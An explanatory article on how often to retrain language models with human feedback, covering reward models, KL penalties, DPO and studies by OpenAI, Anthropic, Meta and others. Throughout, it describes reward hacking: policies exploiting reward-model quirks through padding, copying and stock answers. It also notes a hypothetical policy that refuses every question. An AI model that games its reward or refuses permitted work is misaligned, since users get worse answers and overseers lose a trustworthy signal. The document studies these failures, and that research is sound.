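# How often to retrain a language model on new human feedback, and how quickly it approaches human quality

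## What does one round of retraining on human feedback involve?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of what it writes. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing to predict how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. This makes the model fluent, but a fluent continuation of a request is often not a useful answer, and for most requests nobody can write a formula for "useful" that a computer could maximise. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this gap an objective mismatch and describes RLHF as an attempt to infer the missing formula from people's choices. The method became popular in 2017 through work on simulated robots and Atari games, and researchers later applied it to language models.

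Developers can collect human judgements of a model's text, retrain the model on them, and then collect judgements of what the retrained model writes. Each cycle is a round, and the interval between rounds, measured in weeks or in judgements collected, is the cadence. What happens in a round affects how short that interval should be and how many judgements it takes before readers like the model's text as much as a person's.

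### Collecting the judgements

Before the first round, developers usually train the model to imitate examples of good responses, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. The result is the first policy, meaning the language model seen as a rule that turns a prompt into a response.

The round itself begins with collecting samples. At OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did this with summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. For each post, they drew summaries from several sources, including the current policy, and sent pairs to hired labellers, who picked the better one. Each choice is called a comparison, or preference label. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected comparisons during chats in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. At each turn, the crowdworker saw two possible replies,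 picked one, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked labellers to rank four to nine responses at a time. Ranking nine responses produces 36 pairwise comparisons, but they are not independent evidence. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a single pass over it made the next stage of training overfit, so they went back to treating each ranking as one unit. Comparing label counts across projects therefore requires knowing what each project counted, such as rankings or pairs.

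### From comparisons to scores

The later training requires scores for far more responses than people could read, so developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. They usually build it from the language model itself by replacing the final layer, which produces token probabilities, with a new one that produces a score.

What links scores to human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s statistics of paired comparisons. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

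$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.2. The exponentials of these scores are about 3.32 and 1.22, and 3.32 divided by their sum is 0.73, so the formula predicts that people will pick A about 73% of the time. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 5.2 and 4.2 also give 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of two gives about 88%. Since the zero point is arbitrary, developers fix it by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

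Fitting means adjusting the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For each comparison the training minimises

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function on the right-hand side of the formula above. In the worked case, if the labeller picked A, the loss is 0.31 and the scores barely move. If the labeller picked B, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is almost three times as large. A surprising label therefore teaches the reward model more than an expected one.

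All this assumes, as Chaudhari and colleagues state, that a hidden reward function governs people's choices and that a neural network can approximate it. The formula allows for some disagreement because it predicts probabilities rather than definite choices. But it doesn't account for two groups of labellers wanting different things, so the reward model averages over their preferences.

### Updating the policy

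Next, the policy generates responses to a large set of prompts and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. This stage takes computing time but no new human labels, because nobody reads the responses. Bai and colleagues ran it on 137,000 prompts from their earlier data and 369,000 written by a language model.

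Left to itself, this process would push the policy towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. The score would go on rising while quality, as people see it, stalled or fell, which is the failure known as overoptimisation. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a policy that does nothing but maximise a safety score: it would tend to refuse every question. The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, normally the supervised fine-tuned one. The full objective is

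$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log[\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)]$ over the policy's own responses. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model incurs a penalty of 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, so it is worth producing only if its score offsets that penalty. Stiennon and colleagues say the KL term discourages the policy from collapsing onto one stock answer and keeps its responses close to the kind the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are somewhat reliable.

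The policy that exactly maximizes this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. For the two responses scored 1.2 and 0.2, a $\beta$ of 1 multiplies the odds of the better one by 2.7, and a $\beta$ of 0.1 multiplies them by about 22,000. The value used in practice varies a good deal. Bai and colleagues set theirs at 0.001 and suspected that they could have dropped the penalty altogether.

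In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearranged the solution for the best policy to express the scores in terms of that policy. Each score equals $\beta \log[\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)]$ plus a term that cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. Developers can substitute this expression for the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

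### Starting again with the new policy

The next round draws its samples from the updated policy, because judgements of the old policy's responses become less useful as the new policy's responses diverge from them. Ouyang and colleagues write that the collection and training steps "can be iterated continuously", though most of their comparisons came from the supervised policies that preceded reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues also describe a repeatable sequence but report that they did not follow it precisely, because they kept changing their procedures while collecting labels. Bai and colleagues did repeat the loop regularly, retraining roughly every week.

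In a second round, developers must also decide where to restart training and which model the KL penalty should measure distance from. Bai and colleagues mixed new comparisons with old ones and trained new reward models and policies each time, whereas other developers keep adjusting their existing models. Xiong and colleagues, who run direct preference optimisation in rounds, keep the original model as the reference throughout, and they contrast this with a concurrent method that resets the reference to the previous round's policy. Resetting the reference limits how far the model can move in each round but, unlike a fixed reference, not how far it can move in total.

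### Learning from written critiques

A comparison records which response a person preferred and nothing about why. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, built a different loop around critiques, which are written comments on what is wrong with a response. They call it imitation learning from language feedback, and one round of it runs as follows:

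1. The policy writes a first output for each document in the round's set, for example a summary of a Reddit post.
2. A person reads the document and the output and writes a critique.
3. A language model receives the document, the output and the critique, and writes several rewrites.
4. A scorer picks the rewrite that best takes up the critique.
5. Developers fine-tune the policy on the chosen rewrites by ordinary supervised learning, and the next round begins with the updated policy and new documents.

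Suppose a post asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit, and the summary describes the flat but omits the question. The critique might be "leaves out what the writer wants to know". The rewriting model then produces, say, five new summaries, most of which mention the deposit. The policy's training example includes only the post and the winning summary, not the first attempt or the critique. This trains the policy to write the better summary on its first attempt, without a critique.

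Scheurer and colleagues score each rewrite without comparisons, by asking an instruction-tuned language model whether the new text incorporates the feedback. The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", so a rewrite scores 0.75 if the model puts 0.6 on "Yes" and 0.2 on "No". Such answers shift with the wording of the question, so Scheurer and colleagues average the score over five wordings.

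Algorithm 1 in their paper repeats the whole procedure K times, but their summarisation experiment ran it only once, so it does not show what a second round of critiques would add. The experiment also departed from the algorithm in its choice of models. People criticised summaries from text-davinci-001, an instruction-tuned model, but the team fine-tuned the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

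A thousand critiques are also not equivalent to a thousand comparisons. A comparison settles one yes-or-no question, while a critique takes longer to write but can identify the exact fault.

### Offline, periodic and online schedules

Retraining schedules can be distinguished by how many labels arrive between updates of the response-writing policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes three schedules, each using 200,000 training prompts with one comparison per prompt. The prompts come in batches of 64, and the periodic schedule updates the policy after every 400 batches.

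| Schedule | Labels between updates | Source of the responses in each comparison | What an update does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | All 200,000 | The starting policy throughout | Fits one reward model, then trains one policy |
| Periodic | 25,600 | The policy from the latest round | Trains both models afresh from their starting points, on all labels so far |
| Online | 64 | The policy as of the last batch | Adjusts the existing reward model and policy slightly |

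At 25,600 labels a round, the label budget covers not quite eight periodic rounds, compared with more than 3,000 online updates. An "update" here means a change, based on new feedback, to the policy that writes the next responses for judging. Offline training also changes the policy's parameters many times, but no one judges the changed policy's responses. Periodic training can approach the online schedule as the period shrinks, but retraining from scratch every 64 labels would take far too much computing, so the online version adjusts its existing models instead.

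In these runs, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model than the one being trained, replaced all the human labellers. Asghari and colleagues had it score both responses, used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the scores into a probability of preferring the first, and chose at random with that probability. With scores of 1.2 and 0.2, this simulated annotator would pick the first response 73% of the time. Much of the evidence on how often to retrain comes from simulated annotators like this one, which don't get tired or change their preferences over time.

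The terms "offline" and "online" can be misleading in the older literature. Stiennon and colleagues call their procedure "offline", although they alternated between labelling large batches and retraining. Bai and colleagues call theirs "online" but note that this usage is unconventional, since they trained a new model at each iteration. Both procedures are periodic in the table's terms.

### Win rate and parity

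To find out whether a round helped, evaluators show judges two responses to the same prompt, one from the model and one from an opponent. The win rate is the share of these contests that the model wins, and its meaning depends on the opponent. Stiennon and colleagues compared their policies with the reference summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. Ouyang and colleagues used a supervised fine-tuned model as their main baseline, and Asghari and colleagues used the policy from which training began. A win rate of 50% against that starting policy means that training has achieved nothing. When the opponent is human-written text, 50% is parity, meaning that judges choose the model's text as often as the human text. Parity is easier to reach against a hurried forum poster than against a paid professional.

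Evaluators also differ in how they compute the figure. Those who use human judges count votes, while Asghari and colleagues average the simulated annotator's preference probabilities over 1,000 prompts held out of training. If that annotator preferred the trained model with 55% probability on every prompt, the average would be 55%, but counting which model it favoured on each prompt would give 100%.

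Some papers report Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, instead of win rates. The two are interchangeable because Elo uses the same curve as Bradley-Terry on a stretched scale. By Bai and colleagues' conversion, a one-point difference in reward-model score equals about 174 Elo points, which corresponds to a win rate of 73%. Sampling error limits how precisely any of these measures can identify parity. With 1,000 independent votes, a model exactly level with its human opponents would still have a win rate between about 47% and 53% in most evaluations.

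## Why does old feedback lose value, and what should each new round keep?

Old comparisons lose value because the policy changes. Ten rounds after a labeller chose between two summaries, the record of that choice is still accurate, but the policy now writes summaries that resemble neither one. The reward model's scores for these new summaries are therefore based on judgements of a different kind of summary. Statisticians call this distribution shift: the cases a model has to handle no longer resemble the cases used to fit it.

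*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length to illustrate the problem. Suppose the longer of two answers from an early policy is usually better, perhaps because the short ones leave things out. A reward model trained on those comparisons will give higher scores to longer answers, and on those answers it will mostly be right. Reinforcement learning then makes the policy's answers longer, and the score keeps rising even after the extra words stop adding anything. The dataset contains no comparisons between a full answer and a padded one, so training the reward model on it does not correct the error. Gao and colleagues had seen this in practice, when some of their optimised policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

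Collecting more comparisons from the early policy does not fix this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why. A reward model usually cannot reproduce human preferences exactly, so even the best fit contains errors. Fitting concentrates them on responses that the early policy rarely writes, where they add least to the training loss. As training changes the policy, some of those rare responses become common. The parameters that best fit the early policy's outputs then no longer best fit the current policy's, even with unlimited comparisons from the early policy. This argument depends on the reward model being too limited to match human preferences everywhere, which is consistent with the experiments below, where larger reward models repeatedly hold up better.

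### Why the best responses are the hardest to score

Bai and colleagues retrained weekly because of where their reward models made errors. They first checked calibration, or whether the predicted preference probabilities matched people's choices. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

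When Bai and colleagues kept only pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, their reward model's accuracy fell as the threshold rose. They offer several reasons. Telling two good replies apart may take more ability, the dataset contained few very good replies to learn from, and two high-scoring replies tend to have similar scores, which makes them harder to rank. New comparisons of replies from a better policy directly address only the shortage of good replies.

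To see how reinforcement learning exploits weaknesses in a reward model, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They trained policies against one reward model and scored the results with the other. The two sets of scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other because the policy had learned to exploit its quirks. Larger reward models were more robust. The researchers caution that two reward models may share the same weaknesses, so this test can miss some of the overoptimisation.

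To give the reward model the examples it lacked, the team had people compare replies from the latest policies. The team used its final reward model to score held-out replies from three stages of the project: the original model, the original model with best-of-n sampling (usually the best of 16), and the policies from weekly retraining. Scores improved from each stage to the next. The original model produced few high-scoring replies, and the later stages produced many more. This is good evidence that new policies supply the missing examples, but weaker evidence of how much better the replies were, because the policies were trained to score well on the same line of reward models.

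The final reward model matched crowdworkers' preferences in 74% of held-out pairs from the original model, 70% from best-of-n sampling and 67% from the retrained policies. It had trained on comparisons from all three stages, so the drop wasn't caused by a complete lack of recent examples. Bai and colleagues took the drop as a sign that better replies are harder to tell apart. The retrained policies also supplied the smallest share of the helpfulness comparisons, which may explain part of the drop.

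Reinforcement learning narrows the range of replies a policy gives, which limits what the next reward model can learn from fresh outputs. Bai and colleagues partly offset this by deploying several snapshots of the policy at once, taken from different points in training and from different rounds.

Their harmlessness data contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request, because crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and picked the *more* harmful reply each time, which made the conversations progressively worse. As a result, policies could reach the top of the harmlessness range with stock answers, and at one stage many of them recommended therapy to anyone who expressed any displeasure. More labels of the same kind would not have fixed this. The team planned to ask crowdworkers for the best reply instead.

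Even after the weekly updates, the reward model predicted much larger gains than crowdworkers' choices showed. Part of the gap came from a shift in the conversations themselves. During training, the reward model scored single replies added to conversations that other models had produced, whereas crowdworkers talked to the new policies from the first message. When the team scored the crowdworkers' actual conversations, a significant part of the gap disappeared. New comparisons therefore need to reflect both what the new policy writes and how people will use it.

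### How overoptimisation grows with distance

Before 2022, researchers had often observed overoptimisation but rarely measured it, because tracking true quality throughout training takes many human labels. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human annotators. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They trained a policy against each smaller model and tracked the scores that both the smaller and the larger model gave it. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the larger model's score rose, peaked and fell.

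For reinforcement learning, the annotator's score followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

The distance $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward model's guidance gets worse with distance. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, chosen only for illustration, the true score is 2.6 at a distance of 5, 3.1 at 10, 2.0 at 20, and below zero at 30. A developer who could see only the reward model's score would have no reason to stop at 10.

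Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they stayed useful as the policy moved further from its starting point. More data helped too, although reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments varied the number of comparisons but did not produce an explicit law for its effect, so a developer cannot use the curve to work out how far a policy can safely move on, say, 10,000 labels. In these runs, the usual KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues suspected that this result was sensitive to their settings.

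They did not run multiple rounds, but they worked out what their curve would imply. Suppose a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each. Every stage contributes $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta \log(d/k))$, and the $k$ stages add up to

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The gain from $k$ rounds over a single round is $\beta d \log k$. In units of $\beta d$, the second round adds 0.69, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29. In the illustrative case, four rounds would raise the score at a distance of 20 from 2.0 to 10.3.

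That figure is optimistic. The derivation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. It also implies that dividing the total distance into ever more rounds would bring unlimited gains, which is why Gao and colleagues say it can hold only up to some number of rounds. Retraining also doesn't remove the loss caused by random noise in a reward model's scores. When scores are noisy, picking high ones partly means picking lucky ones, even among familiar responses. This loss is part of $\alpha$, which the number of rounds does not affect.

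### Four rounds with a simulated annotator

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the feedback rounds whose effects Gao and colleagues had only calculated. They fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter policy on example responses from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions for testing feedback methods. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a simulated annotator with 7 billion parameters chose between them. They then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model (160 million in some runs) and optimised the policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy on 2,000 instructions kept out of training. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds, and one with four.

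The experiment varied what each round inherited from earlier ones: the comparisons, the reward models and the policy itself.

Wolf and colleagues trained each new reward model on the latest 1,000 comparisons, on a sample of about that size drawn from every round, or on everything so far. For this test, they restarted the policy from the supervised model each time and used only the newest reward model. Training on everything worked best, most clearly at KL divergences between 50 and 200, and the ranking of the three options was already visible in the second round. Past a divergence of about 200, the simulated annotator's scores for the first-round policy fell sharply below zero, while scores for policies from later rounds stayed positive under all three options. A divergence of 200 over a response of 256 tokens, the longest allowed, means the policy makes each token on average about 2.2 times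 as likely as the supervised model does.

In samples of equal size, a mixture of old and new comparisons did slightly better than new comparisons alone, so pooling seems to have won mostly because it provided more data. This result also means that the old comparisons had lost little of their value. A likely reason is that each policy restarted from the supervised model and, as it trained, again produced the kinds of response that earlier rounds had covered. Ensuring that no instruction appeared twice in the sample made only a modest difference.

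However, rounds of 1,000 comparisons are very small. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 to do much better than chance, and although the two set-ups differ, a reward model with so little data will benefit from almost any addition. A developer who collects 50,000 comparisons a round might gain less from keeping the old ones. Pooling also means that each round's reward model takes more compute to train than the last.

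A developer could keep the old reward models and combine them with the newest one. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all reward models so far, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' parameters into a single new model. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these methods clearly beat using the newest model alone. This isn't very surprising, since an average that includes the first-round model still gives weight to a model that was trained on no examples resembling the current policy's outputs.

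At 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both worked much better, and by the fourth round they performed almost as well as pooling the comparisons. Combining reward models does not reliably help, though. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), a study of how policies exploit different reward models, found that an ensemble of reward models from different families lowered judge-rated quality. In those experiments too, the reward model's capacity mattered more than whether it came from the same family as the policy.

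Each new round can restart the policy from the supervised model, which discards the previous round's optimisation, or continue from the latest policy. Wolf and colleagues also tested a compromise that starts each round from a blend of the previous round's initial and final parameters.

Restarting was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, and their average score from the simulated annotator stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted from the supervised model, with comparisons sampled the same way, improved every round, so the starting point made the difference. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to prolonged training, which narrows the range of the policy's outputs. If a policy produces almost nothing but the same bad responses, the reinforcement-learning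 algorithm has few better ones to reward, however accurate the new reward model is.

The blended start improved steadily but did not catch up with restarting within four rounds, and it could not recover the most overoptimised runs. The larger reward model helped it considerably, and the team suspects that with more rounds it might match or overtake restarting. Restarting is limited because every round must repeat the same learning in the same number of training steps.

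### Why the gains shrank and some overoptimisation remained

Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Each new reward model agreed more closely with the simulated annotator on the responses that the policy produced, so the next round had less disagreement to correct. When equal rounds are pooled, the second doubles the number of comparisons, the third adds half as many again and the fourth adds a third. Reward-model accuracy tends to grow with the logarithm of the data. In Bai and colleagues' fit to their helpfulness comparisons, each doubling added about one percentage point. Each round should therefore bring a smaller gain than the last, much as Gao and colleagues' formula predicts, although that formula describes a policy that continues from where it stopped, and the best results here came from policies that went back to the start.

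Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds under every combination. Average scores can hide this, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of reward model and annotator scores, after putting both on a common scale. In every round the two distributions grew more alike until the policy's outputs resembled those in that round's comparisons. With further optimisation they diverged again, fastest in the first round. A new round moves the range of outputs that the reward model scores reliably further out, and another 6,000 training steps then take the policy beyond it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes shortening the time between reward model updates by making lightweight ones while the policy is still training.

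Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old comparisons to suit the new policy instead of collecting new labels. Each pair's weight is the probability of its two responses under the current policy divided by their probability under the first policy. If both responses have become three times as likely, for example, the pair counts nine times as much. Comparisons that still resemble what the policy writes therefore have more influence on the reward model. On summarisation and chatbot tasks, Ackermann and colleagues report better final policies than standard PPO or direct preference optimisation produced. The method is limited because their bound on the reward model's error grows with the largest weight. Once the policy has moved far, a few pairs can dominate the fit, and reweighting cannot supply judgements that people never made.

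Retraining could also entrench errors instead of removing them. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the policy's outputs determine what the next reward model learns from, while ordinary policy training treats the reward model as fixed. If the policy exploits a kind of response that the reward model overrates, it fills the next dataset with such responses. In simulations with a small neural network and a known best answer, standard retraining first approached that answer and then drifted away, although one would expect accurate labels on the overrated responses to correct the reward model. The drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true preferences. The reward model in the main simulation learned from a sliding window of only 50 recent samples, so pooled feedback might well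 give different results.

Gauthier and colleagues then tested a correction for this effect in a language-model experiment with a 1-billion-parameter policy, 500 rounds of small updates and another language model as the annotator. On 817 test questions, a version that consulted the annotator when choosing which responses to train on beat standard retraining in 63% of the contests that were not ties. A more practical version, which estimated the correction from successive reward models, won 55%, with 374 ties. Both results favour the correction, but they do not show that standard retraining made the policy worse than it was at the start, because the reported contests do not include the starting model.

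### How far the small experiments carry

A 410-million-parameter policy is tiny by current standards. It may still show how overoptimisation develops, but not how good the final text will be. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the annotator's score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. This evidence is limited because they compared only two sizes, and even the larger is small today.

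The size of the reward model is a bigger concern, because it changed some of Wolf and colleagues' results. Going from 70 to 160 million parameters made combined reward models competitive and improved the blended start. Their preference for pooled comparisons and a fresh start did not change, so it seems more likely to hold at larger scale than the poor results of the alternatives, which may be specific to small reward models. Bai and colleagues had already pooled comparisons and trained new policies at 52 billion parameters with human labels. Their crowdworkers preferred the results, but Bai and colleagues did not test this approach against the alternatives.

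Simulated annotators also leave some doubt because they imitate human ones only partly. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, whose set-up Wolf and colleagues largely followed, explain that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. To imitate this, the annotator is usually much larger than the reward models that learn from it. But the annotator is itself a neural network trained on preferences, and it may share errors with the smaller ones. A policy could then exploit a shared error while the scores from both the annotator and the reward models went up. Gao and colleagues add that a simulation cannot detect the gap between what labellers choose and what they want.

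The finding about pooling probably depends most on this simplification. A fixed annotator's old and new labels never conflict, but human standards can change. Bai and colleagues did not keep the same crowdworkers throughout, and they thought the quality of the crowdworkers' work had probably improved during the project. They also found that their own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. If labellers become stricter or receive new instructions between rounds, a pooled dataset will contain contradictory judgements of similar responses. Developers might then do better to give older comparisons less weight or have people relabel some of them.

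## How often have developers retrained on annotators' feedback?

Developers who pay annotators have mostly collected labels in batches of several thousand or more and retrained between batches. OpenAI tried nearly continuous retraining in 2019 and gave it up within a year, mainly because it made annotators hard to supervise and software hard to debug.

### Collecting labels while the policy trains

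In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts and to continue stories in a given style. For each prompt, a labeller hired through Scale AI picked the best of four outputs. The first labels covered only outputs the model produced before reinforcement learning, and the team kept collecting labels during reinforcement learning to limit distribution shift.

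A formula set how many labels they needed before training could continue:

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{T}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of training responses so far, $T$ is the planned total of two million, $N_0$ is the number of labels at the start and $N$ the number at the end. Because of the squared term, three-quarters of the labels that follow the initial set are due by halfway through training. If labellers fell behind, training paused until they caught up.

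The team trained the reward model once before reinforcement learning began and retrained it 19 times, at evenly spaced label counts. Each time, they started again from the original language model and used all the labels collected so far, while the policy continued training from where it was. In the largest runs, with 60,000 labels, they retrained the reward model at least every 3,200 labels or so, and more often early in training than late.

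Although this arrangement seemed to help with summaries, it didn't seem to help with stories, and Ziegler and colleagues decided against using it again. Labelling, reward-model training and policy training all ran as one system, so a bug in any part could break the whole run. To find a bug, they often had to switch to offline training and then back. One bug flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty in a run meant to produce cheerful stories. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so with the reward reversed, the policy learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only after training had finished.

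Checking the labellers' work was also difficult. Scale AI tested labellers by mixing in questions that had agreed answers and were based on the original model's outputs. As the policy changed, these test questions began to look different from the real ones. By the time Scale AI identified a poor labeller, some of their answers might already have been used to train the reward model. The team often discovered a drop in quality only after a run had ended.

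The summarisers ended up copying whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news, and labellers liked the results. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The instructions did not tell labellers to penalise copying, and the researchers did not catch the problem in time. On Reddit posts, two researchers picked the same summary out of four about 60% of the time. A researcher and a labeller agreed 46% of the time according to the paper's main text, but 38% according to an appendix. Random picking would give 25% agreement.

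### The move to large batches

Ziegler and colleagues proposed switching to periodic training, with the reward model held fixed while the policy trained. Stiennon and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, did this in 2020. They cited the earlier mismatch between what labellers rewarded and what researchers wanted, and to correct it they moved to large batches and worked much more closely with the labellers. They trained the labellers with detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and dismissed the lowest performers.

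On one subset of summary pairs, labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The labellers' judgement had come much closer to the researchers'. Since both changes happened together, it's hard to say how much the batches contributed. They may have helped mostly by leaving time for the supervision.

Stiennon and colleagues trained four successive reward models on about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and 64,700 labels, according to the counts in their appendix, so they added between about 5,200 and 31,100 labels before each retraining. They had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from and chose what seemed best at the time. By the end, only about 23% of the comparisons included a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Most of the others involved only supervised models and the human-written references.

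The team also tested whether labellers' standards changed between batches. Most batches included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and the reference summaries. Neither source changed, so a shift in how often labellers preferred one to the other would have suggested that their standards had changed. The rate stayed roughly constant.

Ouyang and colleagues don't say how many rounds of feedback they used for InstructGPT or how far apart the rounds were. They must have updated the policy at least once before labelling ended, because some of the responses they compared came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. About 40 contractors ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts for the reward model's training set. Each ranking covered four to nine responses, which gives between 200,000 and 1.2 million overlapping pairs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from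 Human Feedback* (2025) puts the standard recipe of that period at about 100,000 prompts, three times as many.

### Weekly rounds at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues collected a fairly small part of their data while retraining weekly. They first collected 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons with their starting model, then 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons with best-of-n sampling. They then updated the policies roughly once a week for about five weeks, collecting another 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no harmlessness ones.

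Annotators added an average of 4,400 comparisons a week to an existing pool of 96,000 on helpfulness. Each week's labels therefore enlarged the pool by less than 5%, although they compared replies from policies that the older labels did not cover. The developers retrained because there were too few high-scoring replies, a reason that would support retraining every two weeks just as well as every week.

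Anthropic's management of crowdworkers probably made weekly retraining feasible. About 20 prolific workers supplied roughly 80% of the data when the team first reviewed its workforce. The team spot-checked the workers' side of the conversations and did not filter workers by how well their choices matched anyone else's. This approach took less effort than Stiennon and colleagues' supervision, and it may partly explain the crowdworkers' low rate of agreement with Anthropic's researchers.

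### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta ran a larger loop for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that annotators produced 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. That is nearly nine times as many as Bai and colleagues collected in total. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first week to 249,356 in the last, because Meta kept adding annotators and they worked faster with practice. The final three weeks supplied 45% of all the comparisons.

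Meta trained five successive policies, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, rather than releasing a new one to annotators for every batch. That averages one version for roughly every three batches, or about 280,000 comparisons, but the batches grew so quickly that the number of new comparisons between versions probably varied widely. Before each version, Meta collected new comparisons to limit the effect of distribution shift on its reward models.

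Meta updated the policy by rejection sampling until the fourth version, then added PPO. In rejection sampling, the largest model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the team fine-tuned on the chosen answers. Meta trained each early version only on answers from the version immediately before, and the third was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data and reported a considerable improvement, but gave no figures. Keeping old comparisons would not have been enough, because fine-tuning used the answers themselves.

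Annotators also expressed weaker preferences in later batches. They had to say how much better the chosen answer was, and as the models improved, they marked more and more pairs "negligibly better" or "unsure". In the helpfulness data, Meta's final helpfulness reward model matched the annotators' choice on 55% of such pairs, compared with 81% of pairs where one answer was "significantly better". So although the last batch had 45 times as many comparisons as the first, it probably contained less than 45 times as much information about what people prefer.

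Meta retrained Llama 3 on human feedback in six rounds, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In each round, annotators compared answers from two models, and Meta made the prompts harder as the models improved. Meta dropped pairs in which the chosen answer was only slightly or marginally better, which removed many of the near-ties that had built up in the Llama 2 data.

In each round, Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons available, fine-tuned the policy on example answers, and then trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), mainly on the latest batches of comparisons. The answers in those batches came from the best models of the previous rounds, so they resembled what the current policy would write. Training the reward model on old and new comparisons together fits the results of Wolf and colleagues. They did not test DPO, which may depend more on recent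 answers because it trains the policy on them directly. Meta chose DPO over PPO because DPO needed less computing at this scale and did better on tests of instruction following.

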